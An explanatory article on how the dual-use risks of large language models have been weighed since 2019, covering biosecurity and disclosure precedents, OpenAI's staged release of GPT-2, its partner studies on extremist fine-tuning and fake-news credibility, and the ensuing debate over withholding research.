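# Dual-use risks of large language models: how benefits and misuse have been weighed since 2019

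## What dual use means and how earlier fields handled it

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, including answers to questions, software, summaries and technical explanations. They are a dual-use technology, meaning that the abilities that make them useful also help people who intend harm. Since 2019, developers, researchers and governments have tried to limit misuse without losing the benefits. Much of their thinking comes from biology and computer security, fields that faced the same problem earlier.

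A hospital's network administrator gives a model the code of a program the hospital runs and asks it to find security flaws, because she wants to repair them. A criminal who wants to extort the hospital submits the same code and makes the same request. Finding the flaws takes the same skill in both cases, and the two people may use identical words. Because the model receives only the text, it may be unable to tell which person plans to repair the flaws and which plans to exploit them.

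The maker of a single-purpose tool, such as a scanner for software flaws, knows what the tool is for, can check who buys it, and can withdraw it without affecting anything else. A general language model can find flaws too, but it also drafts letters and helps with homework. Its developer cannot list every use in advance, and removing its ability to find flaws would damage its ability to write sound code. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) argue in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that this generality makes the risks of language models far less predictable than those of traditional digital systems.

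### How language models work and who controls them

A language model works by prediction. The program splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how probable each possible next token is. To write, it picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

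p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it.

The calculation depends on the model's weights, a very large set of learned numbers. During training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the tokens that really came next more probable. A model can make good predictions about computer code or chemistry only if its weights capture a good deal about those subjects. Developers don't add these abilities one at a time, and they often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

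Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to turn a model that only predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. It costs far less than the original training, so people other than the developers can afford it. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical notes, and a propagandist might use propaganda to fine-tune the same model.

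Unrestricted fine-tuning requires the weights, which is why the form of release matters so much. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately, study its inner workings and alter it, including the safeguards built into its behavior. The developer does not see the requests and cannot recall the copies. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send in requests and receive text. The developer can then check requests, limit their number, refuse some and close accounts. However, users lose some privacy and independence, and outside researchers can study less.

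### Dual use, misuse and accident

Export law still uses "dual use" in an older, narrower sense. US export regulations apply the term to items with both civil uses and military, terrorist or weapons-related ones, and the practical question is who may buy them. Debates about language models usually use the term more broadly, for a technology that serves both beneficial and harmful purposes of any kind.

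The wider sense could cover nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that kitchen knives are used in many crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest reserving the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, which would exclude the knife but still include the pathogen. Language models are harder to classify because many small harms, such as a million fraudulent letters, can add up to a large one.

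Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) defines malicious use loosely as practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. A swindler who has a model write fraudulent letters to pensioners is misusing it. Misuse differs from accidents, such as a model giving a nurse the wrong dose and harming a patient, and from a model acting on its own, such as by breaking into a computer system that no one told it to access. These problems need different remedies, since checking users' identities may stop the swindler but would not prevent the dosing error.

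### Biology: review of experiments and papers

Biologists faced the problem early because a published method can reach people who could never get into a secure laboratory. In 2004 the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, often called the Fink report after its committee's chair, Gerald Fink, distinguished the risk that someone might steal a dangerous agent from the risk that research results might help someone create a new one. US law already addressed theft by requiring laboratories to register certain pathogens. But no national or international body had the task of judging, before an experiment began, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

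The committee proposed such a review for seven classes of "experiments of concern": those that would make a vaccine ineffective, confer resistance to useful drugs, increase a pathogen's virulence, increase its transmissibility, change the range of hosts it infects, help it evade detection, or enable its use as a weapon. The United States' local biosafety committees, about 400 in all, would look at the plans first and pass the difficult ones to a national committee.

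The National Academies committee preferred to let scientists and journals govern publication themselves. It feared that vague government categories of "sensitive" information would drive researchers away from work on defenses, and it judged that a greater danger than an occasional harmful paper. It also called for a national advisory board, which the government set up as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

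In 2007 the board defined "dual-use research of concern" as research that can reasonably be expected to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment. Almost any advance in biology might eventually contribute to a weapon, so the word "directly" limits the definition to results that a malicious reader could use with little further work.

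By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board did so mainly because it judged that the benefits to science and public health did not justify the security risk. The advice had no legal force, but both journals held the papers back. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers began a voluntary pause in such work, which was planned for 60 days but lasted a year.

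By March the authors had revised their papers and the board had heard new evidence, some of it secret. The board then reversed its position, according to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). Its members unanimously supported full publication of Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. The majority concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly pathogenic and transmissible through the air. It also expected the data to help health officials watch for dangerous strains and worried that secrecy would harm international cooperation.

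The six dissenters drew the opposite conclusion from the same Fouchier manuscript. They considered it "immediately and directly enabling", and they doubted that the benefits would come soon, since viruses in nature might evolve along other paths. The two sides disagreed less about values than about how much the paper would help a malicious reader and how quickly health officials could use it. Nobody could settle either question by experiment. No system existed for giving sensitive results only to people with a legitimate need for them, and all the members agreed that one was needed.

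The NSABB had also observed that review should start before a manuscript is finished. A US policy released on March 29, 2012, while the board was meeting, moved the decision to the funding stage. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) explains how the policy worked. A proposal drew scrutiny if it involved any of 15 listed pathogens or toxins and if researchers could reasonably expect at least one of seven effects, such as greater transmissibility. Reviewers then asked whether the work met the definition of dual-use research of concern. If it did, the funding agency weighed risks against benefits, reviewed a plan to reduce the risks, and could refuse funding.

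Epstein finds two weaknesses in the policy: it held research that might start a pandemic to no higher standard than much less dangerous research, and it covered only government-funded work. A 2013 framework for H5N1 studies addressed the first weakness. It required, among other things, that the new virus could also evolve naturally and that no safer method could answer the same question. Without the requirement about natural evolution, Epstein points out, a laboratory might build a pathogen that was likely to cause an outbreak only if it escaped or was stolen from the research program. The restriction to government-funded work remains. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the United States has no overarching law on biosafety and biosecurity, and enforceable penalties exist only for certain listed agents and toxins.

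The rules have become stricter after several revisions. The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, replaced a 2024 policy and bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Its seven prohibited outcomes closely resemble the 2004 classes. An independent body reviews proposals that might fall under the ban, and agencies have 180 days to issue detailed guidance. The policy does not cover most purely computational research, even when it yields designs for new biological agents, but it applies once someone proposes to make such an agent. Some microbiologists object to the ban. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology argues, in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, that the country should invest in safe facilities and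 training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research" that helps to detect and treat illness.

### Computer security: delay until a fix exists

In computer security, publishing a description of a flaw in widely used software helps users protect themselves but also helps attackers break in. The field adopted a rule about when to publish, called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, then publishes after the maker has confirmed the flaw and distributed a fix. When a flaw affects several companies' products, a third party may coordinate the work. Finders commonly set a deadline after which they will publish anyway, so that a maker cannot bury a report by ignoring it.

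The secrecy is therefore temporary. Once the flaw is published, users learn that they need to update, and programmers learn which mistake to avoid. The practice depends on someone being able to repair the flaw and on most users getting the repair before attackers exploit it. Old devices that no longer receive updates stay exposed. After 2019, people disagreed about whether AI research has any equivalent of a fix.

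### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, drew on both precedents. It had 26 authors, led by Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Others worked at the AI developer OpenAI, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, the security company Endgame, and several universities and policy institutes. The project began with a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. The report covered technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, but not accidents or indirect effects such as unemployment.

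Brundage and colleagues call AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is". A program that checks software for vulnerabilities can be used for both attack and defense, and a drone that delivers parcels differs little from one that delivers explosives. They expected AI to change security threats in three ways if defenses did not keep up.

- **Existing threats expand.** AI makes attacks cheaper, so more people can carry them out, more often and against more targets. The main example is spear phishing, in which an attacker researches a victim and writes a personal message to extract money or information. Automating the research and the writing would let attackers do this on a mass scale, perhaps in languages they do not speak.
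- **New threats appear.** Some attacks are impractical for people alone, such as imitating a particular person's voice convincingly or steering every drone in a swarm. Defenders who adopt AI systems also acquire those systems' weaknesses, which attackers can exploit.
- **The character of threats shifts.** Attackers have usually had to choose between many crude attempts and a few careful ones. AI weakens that trade-off, so the authors expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, and to exploit flaws in AI systems more often.

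These arguments were based on the general properties of AI and illustrated with invented scenarios. They were not meant as definitive forecasts. Most of the systems considered did one job, such as recognizing faces or synthesizing speech. Text generation was discussed mainly as a tool for phishing and propaganda, and the analysis did not focus on the possibility of a single model that could help with many kinds of harm.

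The paper made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers and avoid measures that hinder research unless the benefits justify it. Researchers should consider possible misuse when choosing what to work on, and alert the relevant people when they foresee a harmful application. The field should adopt proven practices from areas such as computer security, above all red teaming, in which experts deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The discussion should include more people, such as ethicists, businesses and the general public.

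Their more contentious suggestions concerned openness, since AI researchers normally published their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether some findings should undergo a risk assessment before publication, as in biology, or be held back for a time, as reports of software flaws are. They also raised the possibility of "central access", in which customers use a system through a provider without obtaining its technical details. This was an early version of the argument for hosted access. They did not expect restrictions on code to succeed fully, because some researchers would not comply and well-funded attackers could resort to espionage. They also worried that companies might cite misuse to hide a competitive motive, and asked anyone who held back research to explain why publicly. A year later OpenAI, where three of the 26 authors had worked, announced that it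 was withholding the full version of its language model GPT-2.

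## The staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, chosen from links that Reddit users had upvoted. Given a headline or an opening sentence, GPT-2 continued the text in the same style, often coherently for a page or more. It also repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water. On familiar topics such as Brexit, it produced reasonable text about half the time.

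The full GPT-2 model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and OpenAI also trained three smaller versions. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI expected such models to improve writing assistants, dialogue programs, translation and speech recognition. It also expected people to use them to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It therefore published only the smallest version and withheld the larger models' weights, the training data and the training code.

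The researchers called this an experiment and admitted they were not sure it was right. They pointed to biotechnology and computer security as precedents. They knew some other groups could reproduce GPT-2, but thought withholding it would limit how many did at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how OpenAI used the time between releases. The report, whose authors were mostly OpenAI employees, came out in August and was revised in November. OpenAI listed the benefits people were already getting from the smaller models, assessed who might misuse the larger ones, and asked outside researchers to test particular risks. It used the results to decide whether to release the next model.

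### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it introduced the term "staged release" for releasing a family of models gradually, with time between releases to study each model, discuss its effects and see how people used it. The approach relied on larger models usually writing more coherently than smaller ones. A smaller model should therefore do less harm, and people's use of it should give some warning about the next one.

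| Month in 2019 | Model | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four models, part of the training data, a simple detector of GPT-2 text |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report and a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | The revised report and a stronger detector |

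OpenAI's early announcements give the smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, but these are the same models.

Before releasing the 355M model in May, OpenAI considered how easily various users could get coherent text from each model size and how much human work that took. It also considered how soon others would publish something similar, what misuse people had already shown to be possible, how strong the demand was for beneficial uses, and what outside experts advised. It judged the 355M model riskier than the smallest one but much less risky than the full one, and believed many groups could already train a comparable model. It did not say how much weight it gave each consideration or what finding would have stopped the release.

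### The benefits

Solaiman and colleagues based their account of the benefits on uses that people had already found for GPT-2. They grouped these into five areas:

- In software engineering, a program called Deep TabNine suggested how to complete a line of code. A former OpenAI intern had developed it and trained it on about two million files from the code-sharing site GitHub.
- In writing, researchers at the company Grammarly used GPT-2 to correct grammar, and the AI company Hugging Face built an editor in which writers could ask for a continuation of their text.
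- In art, people used the model to write poetry and other literary work.
- In entertainment, they built games and chatbots.
- In health, a system called Doc Product answered medical questions. Its developer presented it as a proof of concept and did not intend it for real patients.

Other language models had already helped researchers analyze biomedical literature and draft radiology reports. Solaiman and colleagues concluded from this variety of uses that larger versions of GPT-2 would bring further benefits. That was a reasonable expectation for a general-purpose tool. The list shows that GPT-2 was useful in many ways, but it does not estimate how many people used these products or how much time they saved. It also groups a finished coding tool with a medical prototype.

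### Who might misuse the model

People who misuse a model rarely disclose it, so OpenAI had to look for harm in other ways. It consulted security experts, talked to policymakers in defense and intelligence, and built demonstrations of possible abuses. It also monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organized hate movements.

Solaiman and colleagues sorted potential abusers into three tiers by skill and resources. People in any tier might want money, pursue a political aim or enjoy causing confusion.

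The lowest tier consists of people with little skill and few resources, who may be motivated by ideology or just curious. They can still do damage. In 2016 Twitter users bombarded Microsoft's chatbot Tay with offensive messages, and because Tay learned from its conversations, it began to post offensive messages of its own. GPT-2 did not learn from its users, but anyone could steer it toward abusive text with a hostile prompt. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that developers should expect such behavior when they build products on a language model.

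People in the tier above these amateurs have moderate programming skills and are able and willing to build a malicious product, such as a generator of fake news articles or a program that floods forums with spam. By 2019 programmers had already connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord. These connections had innocent uses, but malicious groups also organized on both sites. Solaiman and colleagues expected that it would take considerable time to turn such tools into a working operation, and they judged the immediate risk to be minimal.

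The highest tier consists of advanced persistent threats, which are skilled, well-funded and often government-backed groups that pursue a long-term agenda. These groups were the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and OpenAI found them the hardest to observe. It said it could not devote significant resources to countering them and that governments and specialized companies were better equipped to do so. It knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

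OpenAI's staff found discussion of misuse on the public forums but no direct misuse. It followed the press coverage in February and had declined by mid-May. Most participants seemed to understand little about machine learning. A few announced explicit plans, but OpenAI saw no sign that they could carry them out, and nobody appeared to be sharing malicious code. In November OpenAI reported that it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but still no code, written instructions or actual cases.

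OpenAI kept its monitoring methods secret because people tend to leave a forum once they learn that someone is watching it, a problem that researchers who study extremist groups also face. The secrecy kept outsiders from judging how many forums OpenAI had covered, or how thoroughly. Solaiman and colleagues stressed that their results did not rule out misuse, particularly by groups working on the scale of a state.

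The value of such a result depends on how likely the monitors were to notice misuse if it occurred. Let p be the probability that a group misuses the model and d the probability that monitoring would catch it, and assume that there are no false alarms. If the monitors see nothing, the probability of misuse becomes

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 20 percent. If the monitors would catch amateurs 80 percent of the time, seeing nothing lowers the probability to about 5 percent. If they would catch a state-backed group only 5 percent of the time, it falls only to about 19 percent. OpenAI had therefore learned almost nothing about the groups it considered most capable, though it had learned something about people who discuss their plans in public.

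### Sharing the withheld models

OpenAI could not study every risk itself, so it gave four institutions access to the larger models before releasing them. Cornell University studied whether readers believed generated news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use the models. The University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could recognize text from fine-tuned versions of GPT-2. The University of Oregon developed tests for social bias, which can harm people even when nobody intends misuse.

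Some partners received the model itself under a legal agreement, and others used it through a secure interface. Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the agreement's terms so that other organizations could adapt them:

- The partner could use the model only for research that both sides had approved. It could not sell the results, pass the model to anyone else or publish work derived from it without permission.
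- The partner had to report on its progress every four weeks and write a final report.
- The partner had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on grounds of safety.
- OpenAI's liability was limited, while the partner's was not.
- Access ended with the evaluation period. Either side could end it earlier with 30 days' notice.

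OpenAI's agreement was a small, private version of the restricted sharing that the US biosecurity board had wanted in 2012, and an early example of vetted access to a language model. But each agreement took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that no standard contract would suit everyone. The partners were also studying a product whose maker controlled their access and could delay or block their papers, though only on safety grounds, which gave them some protection.

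### Middlebury: can a model learn an ideology?

Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, of Middlebury's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism, investigated whether extremists could use GPT-2 to mass-produce propaganda. They had noticed that extremists often try to overwhelm discussions on sites such as YouTube and Reddit. These comments need to be only loosely relevant, as long as they promote the extremists' ideology. The researchers thought such text might attract recruits or signal to existing members.

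They assembled four collections of extremist writing and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each:

- The white supremacist collection contained manifestos by five men who had carried out or attempted mass shootings.
- The jihadist collection contained several years of speeches by the leader of the Islamic State, in English translation.
- The anarchist collection included 22 issues of the magazine *Green Anarchy* and an introductory book.
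- The Marxist-Leninist collection contained works by Lenin and Mao, Muammar Gaddafi's *Green Book* and a treatise by Peru's Shining Path. The researchers used older works here because few recent ones by non-state groups exist.

Each model then had to complete the sentence "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The researchers used the last sentence of each answer as the next prompt and joined four passages into a longer text, which let them see whether the model stayed on topic. They collected about 50 of these texts from each model, and several dozen that it produced without a prompt.

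There is no accepted way to measure ideology, so the team used indirect measures. They identified the ten most distinctive words in each model's output and found that the fine-tuned models used the vocabulary of their sources, while ordinary GPT-2 covered a wide range of subjects. They also used an algorithm to sort the texts into four topics, which clustered clearly by ideology. With another sorting method, most of the topics were again easy to recognize, but right-wing extremism was not.

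The models also made mistakes. At one point the white supremacist model's output attacked Christianity for several lines before returning to its usual attacks on Islam. One of the manifestos in its training data sets out arguments against Christianity to rebut them, and the model had apparently reproduced the arguments without the rebuttal. A sample from the anarchist model reads much like a newspaper column on inequality, with income statistics.

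In November OpenAI summarized the study as showing that extremist groups can misuse GPT-2. The study showed only that researchers with a modest collection of texts could make GPT-2 write in the vocabulary, and usually the spirit, of an ideology. The researchers had not yet tested whether readers would mistake the output for human writing or find it persuasive, although they planned to survey experts and laypeople. Researchers writing for CREST, a British center for research on security threats, later called the Middlebury work a much-needed first exploration, but considered it still untested whether fine-tuning could produce truly credible extremist text.

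Newhouse and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognize. But the detector almost never labeled human writing as machine-generated, so they argued that if it flagged even one or two percent of an account's posts, an investigator would have good reason to look closer.

### Cornell: do readers believe generated news?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain, founder of the privacy group Politiwatch, tested the fear that had dominated coverage of GPT-2. They gave the models the opening of a *New York Times* article about the US seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and the models wrote the rest.

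For their first surveys, in the summer of 2019, Kreps and McCain generated 20 stories with each model and picked the three or four most readable by hand, as a propagandist with good English and some spare time might do. About 500 people took part for each model size, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read one text.

About 66 percent of readers found the 355M model's stories credible. Around 75 percent found the 774M and 1.5B models' stories credible, statistically similar to the result for the real article. Results varied between groups of readers. In August OpenAI cited a group in which 72 percent considered the generated articles credible, compared with 83 percent for the *Times*.

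The hand-picking was less strict than it sounds. The *Appendix* (2020) to the published study says the researchers rejected stories that contained errors of grammar or fact or wandered off the subject. One rejected story turned from North Korea to Easter cake. Its example of a factual error is a story that put a congressman in charge of a nonexistent committee, yet the same committee appears in one of the stories from the 355M model that readers were shown. Some of the model's credibility therefore came from readers who did not notice, or did not mind, that a story was wrong.

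Hand-picked stories show a model at its best, but someone who wanted to publish thousands of articles could not read them all. In October Kreps and McCain ran a second study without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model, all from the first sentence of the same article. A short program removed advertisements and unfinished final sentences but discarded no stories. The researchers then drew 200 of the 300 at random, and about 200 people per model each read one.

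Readers rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

| Model | Hand-picked stories: readers who found them credible | Unselected stories: average credibility, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774M | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5B | about 75% | 6.91 |

The three ratings add up to between 3 and 12, so one point on the final scale equals one step on one question. On average, readers gave the 355M model about 2.7 out of 4 on each question and the 1.5B model about 3.0. The 355M model scored significantly lower than the two larger ones. The difference of 0.19 between the 774M and 1.5B models could be due to chance.

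This last comparison mattered most, because OpenAI had already released the 774M model and was deciding whether to release the 1.5B. Kreps and McCain wrote that the 1.5B model did not have a significantly higher capability for misuse, but they expected the difference to become statistically significant with more participants. Their data could not distinguish a small improvement from none.

The 1.5B model also received more perfect scores, which the average doesn't show. Nineteen of 200 readers gave its story a perfect score, compared with 14 for the 774M model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that the 1.5B model's advantage lay mainly in its best stories. That would matter more to a propagandist who selects the best outputs than to a spammer who publishes everything. But hand-picked stories from the two models had done about equally well, so the advantage was probably not large.

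Readers' comments help explain the scores. Many could not follow the story's logic, and one complained that it described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some suspected "fake news", but none said that a machine had written the text. Others noticed mistakes or missing sources but still rated the story highly because it seemed plausible. The scores for the three models were not further apart partly because larger models improved most in accuracy, while readers cared more about believability than about accuracy.

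A story can be credible without changing readers' opinions. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) also ran an experiment with stories about migrants traveling toward the US border. They found that people's politics affected which stories they believed, but reading the stories did little to change their views on policy. This weakens the simplest version of the fear, that fake articles change readers' opinions.

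Kreps and McCain did not find the result very comforting. In Brookings' *Taking GPT-2 head-to-head with the New York Times*, they argue that Russia's Internet Research Agency, which spread disinformation during the 2016 US election, was trying to entrench existing opinions rather than change them. A flood of dubious text might also cause people to stop following the news. Their experiments could not measure either effect, because each person read one text and answered questions immediately.

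The studies have other limits. Both comparisons of model sizes used a single news article about a distant country, so few readers could check the facts. The participants were more educated and more often Democrats than Americans in general, which the researchers thought might make them harder to fool. The research was also not an independent test of OpenAI's decision. Brundage worked at OpenAI and was a leading author of its release report, and his co-authors had early access to GPT-2 under a non-disclosure agreement. They disclosed all of this, and Kreps paid for the research herself.

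### Why OpenAI released the full model

On November 5, 2019, OpenAI published the 1.5B model and summarized what it had learned. Readers found the model's text convincing, but only slightly more so than the 774M model's, and OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the larger model. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that people could fine-tune the model to produce propaganda, that generated text was difficult to detect, and that researchers still lacked standards for studying bias. It also noted that determined groups could build such models without its help.

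The Middlebury results and the difficulty of detection were arguments against release, and OpenAI did not explain how it had weighed them against other considerations. By the standard of coordinated disclosure, OpenAI should have waited for a fix, and the closest thing to one was a reliable detector of GPT-2's output. In August OpenAI had suggested that a practical detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, but in November its best one reached only about 95 percent. OpenAI released the model anyway and published the detector with it, partly to help other researchers improve the detector.

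By then, withholding GPT-2 gave less protection than it had in February, and the delay served mostly as practice for releasing more capable models. OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Jack Clark, its policy director, had described this aim in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He expected AI researchers to need many precedents for handling high-stakes research, and said OpenAI would have to create them where none existed.

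### Three recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues ended with advice for other developers, most of it drawn from things that OpenAI had found difficult.

They asked the field to build frameworks for weighing benefits against risks, because OpenAI had struggled to judge either before publication. They also wanted people from other disciplines and the wider public to take part when a system would affect them. OpenAI had begun working on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and other organizations.

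Solaiman and colleagues also called for better ways to share the work of analyzing risks. An institution might pass one check to gain access to several models on the same terms, as some researchers already do with genetic data, instead of negotiating a new contract for each model. But every additional partner makes a leak or theft more likely, while limiting access to a few favored institutions would hurt researchers who cannot afford to train large models themselves. They did not propose a way to satisfy both concerns.

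Finally, they wanted developers to talk to one another before publishing. When OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether other laboratories were about to release similar models, and it later had trouble finding out how far others had got in replicating GPT-2. Withholding a model achieves little if a competitor publishes an equivalent the next week. Yet developers have good reasons to keep unpublished work private, and OpenAI's staff often did not know whom to contact.

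### How well the method could weigh benefits against harms

To decide on each release, OpenAI needed to know how much more good and harm the next model would do than the one already available. Kreps and McCain roughly measured one added harm, the 0.19-point increase in credibility. Nobody made the same comparison for the benefits. OpenAI did not report whether the 1.5B model corrected grammar or completed code any better than the 774M model. If its fake news was hardly more convincing, its help to honest writers may have been hardly better either, in which case releasing it would have added little benefit and little harm.

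Even with better measurements, the benefits and harms had no common unit. The benefits were a list of applications, while the evidence of harm consisted of survey scores, word counts and reports from forums. Someone still had to decide how much time saved on typing would justify a somewhat better propaganda tool. OpenAI made that judgment about its own model, whereas outside experts had reviewed the bird flu papers.

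Solaiman and colleagues identified a better measure of harm, which compares the time and expertise a person needs to produce text of a given quality with and without the model. This is close to what researchers now call uplift. The two partner studies showed that GPT-2 could produce usable text, but neither measured how much time or expertise it would save someone who wanted to do harm. Middlebury did not compare GPT-2 with an extremist who copies existing manifestos, and Cornell did not compare it with a paid writer of fake news.

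The intervals between releases may also have been too short for misuse to appear. OpenAI released a new model about every three months and treated the absence of misuse as a reason to continue, but Solaiman and colleagues had argued that building GPT-2 into a malicious operation would be slow. If misuse had been discovered later, OpenAI could have stopped the next release but could not have withdrawn the earlier models, because people had already downloaded the weights.

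The method was also least informative about the people who worried OpenAI most. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills, because a state-backed group could train its own model. Forum monitoring was also most likely to notice these less skilled people. The skill needed to use the model was falling, too. By May 2019, a website called Talk to Transformer let anyone try the newly released model without programming. The researchers expected such tools to keep lowering the skill required for both good and bad uses, so reassuring evidence about amateurs in 2019 would not remain valid for long.

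Solaiman and colleagues thought it "difficult or impossible" for any release plan to eliminate misuse unless developers gave up some of the flexibility that makes a language model useful. For example, once OpenAI had published the weights, it could not allow legitimate fine-tuning while preventing the kind that Middlebury's researchers had tried.

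## The dispute over withholding research, 2019 to 2021

Other AI researchers criticized OpenAI as soon as it announced it was withholding most of GPT-2. They were used to publishing their models with their papers, and OpenAI was the first major research group known to cite safety as a reason for secrecy, according to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*. Within months, other groups had trained similar models and had to decide whether to follow OpenAI's example.

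### The critics' case

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, wrote in a February 2019 blog post that GPT-2 was good work but an ordinary step forward that any of tens of laboratories might take within a month or two. He could not see what OpenAI achieved by withholding a model that others would soon match. He acknowledged the risk, and had himself trained a network in 2015 to fabricate product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He objected that OpenAI had mixed publicity with a shallow discussion of the dangers, which he considered a poor way to start a serious debate.

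Many others complained of hype. OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance, on condition that they all publish on the same day. In The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, the researcher Matt Gardner objected that reporters had seen the large model before any researcher he knew of. François Chollet, creator of the programming library Keras, called the announcement a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*.

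Some critics thought GPT-2 was too weak to be dangerous. Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, judged that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. In the best-known sample, about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. Zhang later added a correction saying that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples, and that the right ones were much closer to OpenAI's hand-picked stories. In Kreps and McCain's surveys, most readers found hand-picked GPT-2 news stories credible, which further weakened his claim.

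Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, doubted that better text would help attackers much. He pointed out that people often make fake news by copying and pasting bits of other stories, and that spam filters look at a sender's internet address and recent activity as well as the writing (Vincent, 2019, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*). This objection is stronger than Zhang's because it applies even if the model writes well.

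Zhang also argued that publicity was the best defense, because people who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with an altered photograph, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons protects no one from fallout. He expected readers to become similarly skeptical of generated text. A reply in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended OpenAI on the grounds that a language model could produce varied fake comments cheaply and in great numbers. Readers who know this may still be unable to tell which comments are fake.

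The remaining criticisms were that withholding the full model hindered science. Without it, other researchers could not check OpenAI's results or build on them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) feared that companies, which already had commercial reasons for secrecy, would treat OpenAI's decision as permission to publish less. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, debated the decision with OpenAI researchers on the program This Week in ML and AI. According to VentureBeat, she argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources but would hardly stop malicious groups from copying it.

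Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, estimated that training a copy of the model would take 80 graphics processors and about $50,000 for a month, and perhaps twice as much after trial and error. A foreign government planning to influence an election could easily afford that, while many of the people who might defend against it could not. But withholding the model would also give everyone at least a couple of months to prepare, and Howard did not decide which consideration mattered more. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, credited OpenAI with reducing the disadvantage to small institutions by sharing the model with trusted partners, though there were only four of them.

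### OpenAI's replies

Miles Brundage, replying for OpenAI, told Vincent that the warning was about both GPT-2 and a broader class of increasingly capable systems, and that OpenAI "should have been more precise on that distinction." OpenAI had told reporters that the model sometimes failed and hoped they would write about the failures. It was also considering how to let more people test the model.

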